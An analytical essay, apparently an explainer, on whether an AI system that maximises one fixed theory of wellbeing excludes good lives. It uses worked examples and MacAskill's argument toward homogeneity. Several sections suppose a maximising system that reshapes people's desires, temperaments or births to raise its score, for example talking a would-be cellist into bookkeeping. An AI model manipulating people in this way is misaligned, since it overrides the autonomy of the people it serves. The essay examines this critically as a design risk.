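# Does maximising one theory of human wellbeing leave room for many good lives?

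## Theories of wellbeing, and two ways to exclude a good life

In philosophy, wellbeing is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Health contributes to it, and perhaps cheerfulness does too, but the term is broader than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Philosophers have long disagreed about what wellbeing consists of. The question becomes an engineering one when someone proposes to build one answer into an AI system and have the system act on it.

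Suppose a government uses a system to draw up school curricula, match people to jobs, advise them on what to study and whether to move, and decide which treatments the health service pays for. Its designers have given it one number to raise, the wellbeing of the population. They compute that number from a *fixed theory of wellbeing*, meaning one account, specified in advance, that the people it applies to cannot revise. The population includes nuns, lorry drivers, parents of six, and a few people who care about little except chess. Many of them live well by any reasonable standard. Would such a system leave room for all of these lives, and what does the answer depend on?

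### Four families of theory

In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire fulfilment and objective lists. His scheme became standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, counts perfectionism as a fourth type of theory.

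For a hedonist, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. A man who eats well, laughs with his friends most evenings and achieves nothing memorable can score very high on this view. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person whatever experiences they most enjoy for the rest of their life. If only pleasure counts, plugging in is a good choice, but most people who consider the offer think it would be a mistake.

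Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates the view with Stoicus, who has no sensory pleasure but is satisfied with his life, and plausibly has a good one. Economists adopted desire theories because choices reveal preferences, while pleasure is hard to measure. Parfit challenges the simple version with the case of a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire counts, the addiction makes the user's life better. So some desire theorists give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed. The life-satisfaction scores that social scientists favour arguably belong here too, since *Life satisfaction theories* presents them as indistinguishable from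 a desire theory about one's life as a whole.

On an objective list theory, certain things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. A physician might have close friends and a deep understanding of her subject, but be gloomy by temperament and have always wished she had been a singer. Her gloom counts against her wellbeing under hedonism, and her unfulfilled wish counts against it under desire theory, but a list theorist can still say that she has a good life.

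Perfectionists locate the good in the development of characteristic human capacities, such as reasoning. They might count as good the life of a mathematician who works at the limit of her abilities for forty years, in some discomfort. Perfectionism overlaps with objective list theories, because a perfectionist can explain that knowledge belongs on the list because acquiring it is part of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes an excellent life from one that goes well for the person living it. This complicates the use of perfectionism as a theory of wellbeing, since an excellent life may require someone to give up some of their own wellbeing for other people or other goods.

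Philosophers have not settled on any of these theories. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey in which just under 1,000 philosophers answered a question about wellbeing. Of these, 53.2% accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 18.6% desire satisfaction and 12.7% hedonism or a close relative, while 20.1% gave some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one view, and perfectionism was not a separate option.) Asked whether they would enter the experience machine, 76.9% said no and 13.3% said yes. The respondents publish in English and mostly work in the analytic tradition, so the figures are no guide to what other people think. A designer who chose an objective list, the most popular answer, would be choosing a view that nearly half of these philosophers did not endorse, and would still have to decide what goes on the list.

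### From a theory to an objective

A theory of wellbeing does not by itself tell anyone what to do. One can hold a highly elitist view of which lives go best and also hold that nobody may interfere with how other people live; on some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to this combination. Turning a theory into something a machine can pursue takes a score for each life, a rule for combining the scores of different people, and an instruction to choose the option with the highest result. In symbols:

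$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\ell_i(a))$$

Here $A$ is the set of options open to the system, $\ell_i(a)$ is the life that person $i$ leads if the system takes option $a$, and $w$ is the score that the theory gives to that life. To *maximise* in this sense is to choose the option in $A$ with the highest score. The theory of wellbeing supplies only $w$, so the designers have to get everything else from other sources.

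Requiring a score is already a strong demand, because scores can only be meaningfully added on a cardinal scale, one on which the gaps between numbers mean something. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) links such a scale to monism, the view that a single value explains the value of everything, and links monism to utilitarianism and economic utility theory. Bentham's hedonism fits such a scale easily, but a list theorist has to say how much friendship makes up for how much ignorance. If some goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, there may be no correct number to give.

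Adding scores across people brings in moral assumptions that no theory of wellbeing contains. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagined dividing income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. If, for illustration, the disabled person gets utility $\sqrt{x}$ from an income of $x$, the wizard gets $2\sqrt{x}$, and there are 100 units to share, the total is highest when the wizard receives 80 and the disabled person 20. Their utilities are then about 17.9 and 4.5, a total of 22.4, compared with 14.1 and 7.1, a total of 21.2, under an equal split. Maximising the total therefore gives less money to the person who was worse off to begin with. Sen also described leximin, a rule that ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the position of the next worst-off. A system using leximin would divide the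 money very differently, even with the same theory of wellbeing.

Seeking the highest total is also optional. A designer could have the system secure enough of certain goods for each person and then stop, which philosophers call satisficing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explained why engineers may drift towards maximising anyway. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Moral theories that also maximise a quantity, especially act utilitarianism, are likely to be easier to build in than theories of rights or sufficiency, but that is no reason to think they are true.

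### Exclusion in ranking and exclusion in outcome

A system built on this pattern can fail a good life at two different places.

*Exclusion in ranking* happens when a theory scores an admissible good life as bad, or as worse than another life when it is not. ("Admissible", defined below, means roughly "good by reasonable standards".) A hedonism that counts only sensory pleasure excludes Stoicus's life in this way. Bentham's version excludes nearly everyone's, because it counts duration without limit. An oyster that felt faint pleasure for long enough would score higher than a fulfilled human being who lives for eighty years. Some hedonists accept this result, while others revise the theory, as Mill did when he added the quality of a pleasure to its duration and intensity.

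*Exclusion in outcome* happens when a theory counts a life as good, but acting on the theory leaves nobody living that life or able to choose it. This can happen even if the theory ranks every life correctly. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, and a theory scores hill farming and town life at 80 points each. Hill farming depends on a village school, a vet and a road cleared in winter, which together cost the public 2 units per person. Town life costs 1 unit per person. Anyone who goes without support falls to 40 points, and the budget is 1,000 units.

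If everybody lives in the town, the total is 80,000. Supporting one hill farmer takes the money that would have supported two people in the town, so somebody else's score drops to 40 and the total falls by 40. The plan with the highest total therefore has no hill farmers. The system closes the school, the vet moves away, and within a generation nobody can become a hill farmer, even though that life scores as highly as any other under the theory.

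The theory never ranked farming below the town, so a critic who inspected only the theory would find nothing to object to. The farms disappeared because of the budget, the costs and the instruction to take the highest total. More money would not be enough to protect them. With 2,000 units, every mixture of hill and town adds up to 80,000, so whether the system keeps the farms depends on whatever breaks the tie. When this kind of effect spreads across a whole society and nearly everyone ends up living the same kind of life, the result is a monoculture.

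The two failures need different repairs. Better scores can fix exclusion in ranking. The scores were fine in the farming case, so the repair there has to change the rule that combines them, the options the system may remove, or who gets to choose.

### Which lives are admissible

Both definitions depend on the word "admissible". An *admissible good life* is a life that a person can reasonably live and count as going well, judged independently of the theory being maximised. The judgement has to be independent because, if the theory itself set the standard for a good life, we could not test whether maximising it excludes good lives.

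If the theory being tested also sets the standard for which lives are admissible, every theory passes. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. On the absurd theory that wellbeing is just the number of blades of grass a person has counted, friendship, music and medicine contribute nothing, so lives devoted to them are not admissible. The theory therefore excludes no admissible life when it scores them at zero. The same reasoning would excuse the hedonist's verdict on Stoicus.

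Sen's lecture calls the solution a *case-implication critique*. This means working out what a principle implies in a particular case and comparing that with people's judgements of the case on other grounds. The comparison is worth making only if those grounds do not come from the principle.

A convinced hedonist can reply that independent judgements about good lives can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an attack on the evidential weight of such judgements as the hedonist's strongest defence. The reply is fair, but it concedes that hedonism can't win by definition. Every theory of wellbeing, including hedonism, ultimately rests on reflective judgement, so a hedonist who rejects the judgement about Stoicus has to argue that it is unreliable.

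Three tests are plausible candidates:

- *Endorsement on reflection*: the person, adequately informed and thinking it over, counts their own life as going well.
- *Recognition across traditions*: people from several different ethical or religious traditions would see the life as a good one, in the way that lists of basic human capabilities have, in Gabriel's words, "found a measure of cross-cultural affirmation".
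- *Compatibility with human needs*: the life does not require anyone to go without what human beings need, such as nutrition, security and some human company.

None of these signs of a good life is fully reliable. People adapt to deprivation and may endorse a life because they have never had the chance of a better one. A tradition can overlook a way of living that is only twenty years old. A lack of company may not count against a hermit's life, because the hermit chose it.

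The tests also differ in how independent they are of the theory being examined. Endorsement on reflection is close to what an informed-desire theorist means by wellbeing, so using it to check an informed-desire theory reintroduces much of the circularity. The needs test has the same problem with objective lists based on basic needs. It also favours moderate naturalism, the thesis that universal facts about human nature limit which lives can be good without singling out one best life. It is sensible to judge a theory by the tests that share the fewest assumptions with it, and to put most trust in cases that pass several. One strong case is a nun who has seen something of the world, endorses her life, belongs to a form of life that several religions honour, and has food, safety and companions. Defenders of a theory that rates her life a failure would need to explain why.

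### What present systems do

Today's language models do not maximise a wellbeing score over the world. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes alignment research as concentrating on a few other targets, including following the operator's intentions, refusing dangerous requests and complying with policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This training does raise a score, but the score rates the model's answers and is not computed from the lives that people go on to lead. Developers also train models on written principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The document describes a character and contains no formula for the good life of a population.

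Nobody has built the government system described above, but pieces of it exist. The constitution asks Claude to support "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" (quoted in Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*), and a model that tries to do so needs some idea of what flourishing is. Training on preferences can give a model a cruder idea that nobody chose because, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They warn against systems that treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximise rather than as a domain in which people author their own lives.

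A partial version can exclude a good life in ranking as soon as it offers advice. In a single conversation, a model can treat a nun's vocation as a problem to solve. Exclusion in outcome requires wider influence. Either the system controls which options are available, as the planner of schools and clinics does, or so many people follow the same advice that the alternatives lose the teachers, customers and neighbours they need. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, by the count that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, so exclusion through advice does not require anyone to put an AI system in charge of a government.

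## The case that one theory can allow many good lives

A single theory of wellbeing can allow many ways of living, much as a single theory of nutrition allows many diets. Nutritionists broadly agree that the human body needs energy, protein, certain fats, and about thirty vitamins and minerals. A vegetarian in Gujarat and a reindeer herder in Lapland can both meet those needs with hardly a dish in common. The theory also allows for differences between people, since a breastfeeding woman needs more energy than one who isn't. But it rules out diets that can't keep anyone healthy, such as white rice alone, even where they are customary.

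Defenders of a fixed theory of wellbeing can also distinguish what a good life consists in from where people find it. In a 1996 book, the University of Toronto philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed as a working hypothesis that welfare (wellbeing) is "unitary at the level of its nature", however many sources it has. *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, a paper on what makes young children's lives go well, quotes this line. If Sumner is right, a nun and a lorry driver can do well for the same underlying reason, although their days have almost nothing in common.

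### How each family makes room

Desire theories produce variety most directly, because people want different things. Most desire theorists hold, as Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, that the stronger a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits the person. For person $i$ living life $\ell$, the score might be

$$w_i(\ell) = \sum_k s_{ik}\, f_k(\ell)$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the strength of the person's desire $k$, and $f_k(\ell)$ is 1 if the life fulfils that desire and 0 if it does not. The rule is the same for everyone, but the strengths come from the person. Take a woman whose desire for a career in chess has strength 9 and whose desire for a large family has strength 1, and a neighbour with the numbers reversed. A life of tournaments without children scores 9 for her and 1 for him, so a planner who applied one formula to both would send them in opposite directions.

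John Rawls's version is more structured. He equated a person's good with the success of the long-term plan that is most rational for that person. Richard Kraut (2008), in *On Philosophy as a Guide to Well-Being*, explains that rationality here roughly means consistency among the person's own aims, and that it gives no basis for judging what those aims are worth. This standard is very permissive, since even the mathematician who counts blades of grass can be doing well if the counting fits with his other aims.

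Hedonists recognise only one good, pleasure, but it can come from any source. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, notes that Bentham used "pleasure" for every form of enjoyment and fulfilment, whatever its cause. Bentham thought that all of these shared a feeling of pleasantness, which people can recognise but not define. James Mill and Henry Sidgwick, also utilitarians, suggested instead that an experience counts as a pleasure because the person likes it or wants it to continue, so pleasures need not feel alike.

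The alternative theory, that liking is what matters, allows more kinds of life to be good. Sumner remembers severe pain in his leg muscles after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without it. On this view, the pain was part of what he enjoyed. Stoicus, who is satisfied without any sensory pleasure, can also do well on such a theory. Sumner would rather call it a theory of enjoyment than of pleasure, and grants that it may no longer strictly be hedonism.

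Objective lists allow different mixtures of goods. Suppose a list contains knowledge, friendship and achievement, each scored from 0 to 10 with equal weight, and nobody has the time and energy for more than 18 points. In whole numbers, 82 mixtures reach 18. A scholar with few friends (9 for knowledge, 3 for friendship, 6 for achievement) ties with a publican who has many friends but reads little (3, 9, 6). The tie depends on the equal weights. If knowledge counts for 10 per cent more than the other two, the 82 scores range from 18 to 19, and the scholar beats the publican by 18.9 to 18.3. The publican still has a very good life, but the list theorist now has to defend the claim that it is slightly worse.

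Perfectionists can argue that humans have many capacities worth developing. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), Kraut holds that the good of any complex organism consists in maturing and exercising its natural powers. Nobody has time to develop all of these fully. A surgeon trains her hands and her judgement, while a choirmaster trains his ear and learns to manage volunteers. Both flourish on this view.

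Each family of theories therefore has at least one version on which the nun, the chess player and the parent of six can all live well. A ranking that excludes some good lives is a fault of particular theories, and designers can avoid it while still using a fixed theory.

### Whether a theory may prefer some lives to others

For much of the history of ethics, philosophers did not want a theory to allow many good lives. Plato and Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life highest, and thought other lives worth living to the extent that they came near it. Most philosophers today presume that no one kind of life is the human ideal. Kraut (1994), in *Desire and the Human Good*, gives Thomas Hobbes as a striking example of the break with the older view. Hobbes denied that there was any greatest good, and held that each man calls good whatever he desires. Kraut thinks the older philosophers were too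 narrow, but had the advantage of being able to criticise people's desires, which he thinks modern desire theorists accept too readily.

Sumner made the modern presumption a requirement. He wrote that a theory of welfare must not contain "any bias in favour of some particular goods or some preferred way of life" (quoted in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*). He starts from the idea that wellbeing is what is good *for* a person, and argues in *The Subjectivity of Welfare* that only a theory based on that person's own attitudes or concerns can explain the word "for".

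He applies this strictly enough to reject classical hedonism. Bentham's account, as Sumner reads it, requires a person always to prefer the more pleasant feeling. Sidgwick's requires a person to be indifferent between real affection and a perfect, equally enjoyable imitation of it. Neither account allows anyone to prefer a painful truth. Sumner's own theory is that wellbeing is *authentic happiness*, which means that a person is satisfied with her life by her own standards, knows the relevant facts, and holds those standards autonomously.

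Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, agrees that many kinds of life are good for people to live, but he denies that a theory may therefore never count one kind as richer than another. He also denies that a theory fails if it takes the form of a list. He argues that if we write the list to cater to the diversity of good human lives, we will find that these lives are united by their relationship to the flourishing of our natural capacities. His strategy, which he calls bottom-up, starts with the variety of good lives and then looks for what unites them, so leaving out the nun would count against a unifying principle.

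If the grass-counter is well informed, has made up his own mind and is satisfied, Sumner has no grounds for rating his life below that of an equally satisfied botanist. Kraut, however, can rate the botanist's life higher because she exercises more of her powers.

Kraut's position is enough to avoid exclusion in ranking. If a life of botany really is better than one of counting grass, a theory that ranks it higher makes no mistake. Sumner's neutrality requirement is also hard to apply to everyone. *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children* points out that parents rightly prefer some forms of life for their small children because they are better for the child. The paper suggests a milder reading of neutrality, on which a theory must only avoid presupposing a concrete form of life, such as one of careful planning rather than spontaneity. Most reasonable theories pass that test.

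I would still keep Sumner's requirement as a warning. Anyone who ranks kinds of life can rank them wrongly, as Aristotle plausibly did when he put the philosopher's life at the top. A system acting on his ranking would apply the mistake to a whole population.

### Theories that depend on what people want

Desire theories, theories of enjoyment and Sumner's view all allow many good lives because people's attitudes differ. But circumstances shape those attitudes, and people who have little often come to want little. Philosophers and economists call this an *adaptive preference*. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves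 malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum reports that their discontent had "gone way up". A planner who measured their wellbeing by satisfaction might therefore have counted the programme as a harm, at least until the water came, and one who went by the desires they had expressed beforehand would have seen little reason to run it.

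Poverty changes what people want without anyone intending it. A system that maximises desire satisfaction would have a reason to change desires deliberately, because it can raise the score either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what they already have. Suppose a school leaver wants to be a cellist, with strength 8, and her training would cost 10 units of public money. A year of skilful advice, costing 1 unit, would replace that desire with an equally strong desire for a vacant bookkeeping job. Both plans score 8, but persuasion saves 9 units that the system can spend on somebody else, so the system has a reason to persuade her even though the theory is neutral between cellists and bookkeepers.

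The designers could tie the score to the desires people have before the system acts. That would remove the incentive to persuade her, but the score would also exclude any desires people develop by learning. A girl who has never heard a cello does not want to play one. For the women in Andhra Pradesh, the score would have counted only the desires they had before the programme.

The usual fix is to count *informed desires*. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, takes one version of this from Peter Railton. On this version, a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she could consider her situation under better conditions, typically with full information and no errors of reasoning. This handles much of the Andhra Pradesh case well, because the women had not known that their conditions were unhealthy and would not have chosen to go back once they had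 seen the improvements.

Hawkins argues that information is not always enough. She develops one of Sen's examples, a wife who lives under her husband's authority and eats too little because the men and boys of her community eat first. If the wife sincerely believes that a woman's proper place is subservient, she may understand every fact about the healthier lives she could lead elsewhere and still not think them better for her.

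Sumner's autonomy condition is meant for such cases, since it discounts values that are not truly a person's own. To apply it, he favours a test like John Christman's, which depends on whether the person would have resisted acquiring the value if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Hawkins replies that a girl who trusts her parents and teachers might not have resisted. She would object to one-sided teaching only if she already valued hearing other sides. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the test against manipulation by an AI system, because people who trusted the system might not resist its influence either.

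Low self-worth is a further difficulty, because a person can know that she is talented and still feel that a better life is not for someone like her. A theorist could require a suitable level of self-esteem before counting her judgement, but Hawkins doubts that people could agree on the right level without first agreeing about which choices are good. The theorist would then be relying on the kind of substantive judgement that desire theories were supposed to leave to the individual.

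Even a sound definition of informed desire would be hard for a planner to use. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter conditions on desires add to the worry about policies that override what people actually want, and that highly idealised preferences cannot guide a social planner in practice. Petersen (2008) finds it unclear which of a person's later, informed assessments Sumner would treat as authoritative. The school leaver might choose the cello at eighteen, knowing all the facts, and at thirty, equally well informed, be glad she became a bookkeeper. If the later judgement is authoritative, a system that can shape that judgement can make its own advice count as correct.

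Objective lists and perfectionism are less vulnerable to manipulation of people's desires. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, a system cannot raise their scores by talking them out of wanting friends. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and may give too little weight to what people have learned from their own lives. Nussbaum therefore starts from a substantive account of central goods and uses people's desires as limited support for it.

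Kraut describes a different combination, suggested by Parfit, in which what is good for someone may be to have such things as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On that theory, the system would not increase wellbeing by persuading people to want something worthless. It might still increase wellbeing by persuading the cellist to take up bookkeeping, because bookkeeping can be part of a good life.

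The theory can score both careers correctly, so her case, like that of the hill farmers, is not one of exclusion in ranking. The comparison with nutrition makes the fixed theory look better than it is, because nutritionists mostly ask whether a diet is adequate, while a maximiser must look for the best option. A caterer could accept all of nutritional science, including that thousands of diets are healthy, and still serve an entire city the same beans and flour because they were the cheapest way to feed everyone.

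## How maximising can narrow lives to one kind

The hill farmers lost their way of life because it cost more than living in town. Maximising can also remove a way of life that costs no more than the alternatives and suits the people who lead it. This depends largely on whether the system can influence what people become or has to take them as they are.

### One hundred people and three kinds of life

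Take an invented population of 100 people. Thirty-four have the temperament for a contemplative life, like the nun's. Another 33 have the temperament for family life, and the remaining 33 for an exploratory life of travel, new trades and new company. All three kinds of life cost the same to support. For illustration, suppose the theory of wellbeing gives each person these scores:

| Temperament | People | In a contemplative life | In a family life | In an exploratory life |
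|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative | 34 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Family | 33 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Exploratory | 33 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

If temperaments are fixed, the system gets the highest total by giving everyone the life that suits them, which yields 306 + 297 + 330 = 933. Sending everyone to explore would cut the total to 732, because 67 people would be leading lives that didn't suit them. So the system keeps all three kinds of life, even though variety is not part of what it maximises.

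Now suppose the system can shape temperaments by designing schools and advising parents, and over thirty years it can bring up a generation in which everybody has the exploratory temperament. The total rises to 1,000, a gain of one point for each of the 67 people who would otherwise have been contemplative or centred on a family. A contemplative life would still score 9 for anyone with the temperament for it, but nobody has that temperament any more. A one-point difference between lives that are all very good has caused exclusion in outcome.

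A system that decides who comes to exist can get the same result without changing anyone. It might advise couples on which embryos to implant, or give housing for larger families only to explorers. It is hard to identify anyone who was harmed, because the people who exist at the end all score 10 and none of them misses life in a convent.

The gap between the scores can be much smaller than one point. If exploring scored 9.01, the varied population would total 900.33 and the uniform one 901. A strict maximiser would remove two kinds of life for a gain of less than a tenth of one per cent. The main protection for variety would then be the resources needed to influence people. If changing someone's temperament used up resources worth half a point of wellbeing, a gap of 0.01 would not justify it, but a gap of one point would. As influencing people takes fewer resources, smaller gaps are enough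 to justify it.

### The argument from Pareto and Anonymity

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a general version of this argument in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks the reader to compare two worlds with the same vast number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. Most people would probably say that Variety is better. MacAskill shows that two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

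- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

The argument goes through a third world, *Variety\**, which contains the same people as Variety, leading their own different lives, but with everyone's wellbeing raised to the level of the best-off person. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety. Variety\* and Homogeneity have the same number of people, all at the same level, so by Anonymity they are equally good. It follows that Homogeneity is better than Variety:

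$$\text{Variety} \;\prec\; \text{Variety}^{*} \;\sim\; \text{Homogeneity}$$

Here $\prec$ means "is worse than" and $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". The last step assumes transitivity, meaning that if one world is better than a second, anything exactly as good as the first is also better than the second.

In the example with 100 people, Variety is the population whose scores total 933. Variety\* would have 34 contemplatives, 33 family people and 33 explorers, each scoring 10. No system could produce that population, because a contemplative life never scores more than 9. The two principles still apply to it, because they are about which worlds are better, whether or not anyone can bring them about.

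Most standard ways of adding up wellbeing satisfy both principles, so they rank the uniform population higher. It is better on the total view, by 1,000 to 933, and on the average view, by 10 to 9.33. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some set level in each life. If that level is 5, the uniform population is better by 500 to 433. Egalitarians, who care about how evenly wellbeing is spread, have no objection, because a world of identical lives is perfectly equal. Even leximin, which divided income so differently from the total view in Sen's example, ranks the 100 explorers higher, because the worst-off person has 10 there and 9 in the varied population.

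Changing the theory of wellbeing does not avoid this problem either. A hedonist and a list theorist may disagree about which life is best, but each ranks some life highest, and the argument then leads to copies of it. MacAskill criticises what he calls *formal welfarism*, the view that levels of wellbeing are enough to compare two worlds. On that view, the variety of lives cannot itself make a world better. He concludes that Pareto and Anonymity need restricting, and proposes the Saturation View, which counts variety as part of a world's value.

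Some people accept the conclusion instead. One reader of Forethought's newsletter finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better, because moving from there to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. In the example, an explorer with a wellbeing of 10 would be given a life worth 9 so that the world could contain a contemplative. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks variety is worth having for its own sake. But it compares two finished worlds, so it doesn't settle whether a system may reshape people who are alive now to get from one to the other.

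MacAskill grants that societies have never faced a clean choice of this kind. Institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have usually made people worse off, as in the case where everyone has to explore and the total falls to 732. He thinks digital minds, if they become possible, could change this. Designers could search for the kind of mind that gets the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources, then run as many exact copies as the hardware allows.

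On the total view, the life they would copy need not even be the best one. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and one kind of life has a wellbeing of 10 and costs 2 units, while another has a wellbeing of 6 and costs 1. Fifty of the better lives add up to 500, and 100 of the worse ones add up to 600. (The average view would choose the better life here, so the two views can favour different monocultures.)

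### When variety survives

Variety can survive maximisation if people differ in ways the system cannot change, if they benefit from one another's differences, if several kinds of life tie exactly for the highest score, or if a rule limits what the system may change. Some of these conditions protect variety much more than others.

Fixed differences between people protected all three kinds of life in the first version of the example. This protection is good while the differences last, because maximising then means keeping people in lives that suit them. It weakens as the system gets better at influencing people, and disappears if designers can choose which minds to create.

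The second condition is the basis of the most natural objection to MacAskill's argument, that a uniform world would be worse for the people in it. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter puts this as a dilemma. The best-off person in Variety has friends who are different from her, but those friends do not exist in a world that contains only copies of her. If the copies believe they have such friends, they are deceived about most of their lives, much like people in the experience machine, and are badly off according to both desire theories and objective lists. If they know the truth, they live in a dull place where nobody meets anyone different. Either way, they have less wellbeing than the person they were copied from.

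This is a good objection to the assumption that a maximiser could copy the best life and keep its score. A classical hedonist can resist the first half, because deception does not reduce wellbeing on that theory if the experiences are just as pleasant. For everyone else, the question is how much variety people need around them, which a small addition to the example can illustrate. Let each person gain, on top of the earlier scores, $k$ points multiplied by the share of the population that lives differently from them. If $p_c$, $p_f$ and $p_e$ are the shares of contemplatives, family people and explorers, and the system can shape everyone's temperament, the total is

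$$W = 100\left[\,9p_c + 9p_f + 10p_e + k\left(1 - p_c^2 - p_f^2 - p_e^2\right)\right]$$

With $k = 2$, the best mixture is 50 explorers, 25 contemplatives and 25 family people, for a total of 1,075. With $k$ at 0.5 or below, 100 explorers is best again. So a mixture is best only if the benefits of difference outweigh the gap between the scores, and even then the system keeps only as many contemplatives as are useful to other people.

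A planner could also meet the objection by copying a community instead of a person. If the planner made a million copies of a village of 500 people who differ as much as real villagers do, everyone would have real friends unlike herself and nobody would be deceived, yet the 500 million inhabitants would lead only 500 kinds of life. MacAskill's statement of the problem allows for this, since it covers populations made up of replicas of "a small number of beings".

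A monoculture may also be better or worse depending on which life it repeats. A third reader imagines copying one very rich life that includes friendship, romance, scholarship, athletics and art. A world full of such lives seems much less impoverished than a world of identical blissful moments. But nobody in it lives like a monk and paints one kind of picture for fifty years. If that counts as a good life, the resulting world still excludes it.

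The third condition, an exact tie, is the least reliable. If several kinds of life yield equally high wellbeing per unit of resources, a maximiser could support all of them, but nothing requires it to, just as nothing required the system with 2,000 units to keep the hill farms. A difference of 0.01 is also enough to break a tie. Uncertainty about the scores does not restore the tie, because a system that maximises expected wellbeing will choose the life with the higher estimate, however rough that estimate is.

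The most dependable condition is a limit on what the system may change, and this limit has to come from outside the theory of wellbeing. If a rule forbids the system to shape temperaments, the highest total it can reach is 933, and all three kinds of life remain. Such a rule is difficult to write because every school shapes its pupils to some extent. Designers would need to specify which influences are acceptable, for example by requiring schools to introduce children to all three kinds of life. They would also need to include decisions about who is born, since a rule protecting only the temperaments of living people would not cover their successors.

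### Why theories come apart under strong optimisation

Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what wellbeing is, but both would vaccinate children, because healthy people usually enjoy life more and get more of what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what is good, warns against reading too much into this kind of agreement. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal. Once people have about as much of them as they can use, further gains must come from what each theory counts as good in itself, which differs from theory to theory.

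The essay gives the example of a life optimised for pleasure alone, which might come to resemble a uniform state of bliss in which the person has fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. A hedonist would say this life keeps getting better, while a desire theorist would say it stops improving and may get worse. The essay compares this to two lists of planned improvements that begin with the same items, such as curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. The people who wrote the lists can cooperate for a long time before the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other.

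A system that maximises pleasure and one that maximises fulfilled desires can act identically when they have few resources, then diverge quickly as they gain more. Suppose each system spends its first 10 units of effort on curing disease, and each unit adds one point on both hedonism and desire theory. Each further unit can go on pleasure, which adds one point on hedonism only, or on fulfilling desires, which adds one point on desire theory only. With 10 units, the two systems do exactly the same things. With 100 units, the hedonist system scores 100 on hedonism and 10 on desire theory. If desire theory is correct, that system has achieved a tenth of what it could have.

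The same is true of mistakes about particular lives. In the example of the 100 people, the theory might overrate exploring, so that people with the exploratory temperament really have a wellbeing of 7 when they explore, while the other scores are right. If temperaments are fixed, this mistake is harmless because explorers are still better off exploring than doing anything else. The system therefore puts everyone in the right life, and the true total is 834.

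If the system can shape temperaments, it produces 100 explorers because it predicts a total of 1,000 points. The true total is 700, which is 200 less than if it had made everyone contemplative. It is also less than if the system had only matched people to lives, so the same mistake does more damage when the system is more powerful.

Designers cannot dismiss the risk of such mistakes while philosophers remain so divided about wellbeing. Forethought makes the stronger claim that even a small remaining disagreement may lose most of the achievable value by the other side's standards. This claim depends on the premise that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best, which an earlier essay in the same series defends. Someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one can therefore reject the claim. The risk in the explorers example doesn't depend on that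 premise and requires only a system strong enough to push people well beyond the lives on which the theories agree.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tries to turn a fixed account of flourishing into one number. It tests how well language models' answers support a person's flourishing in seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, directed the research.

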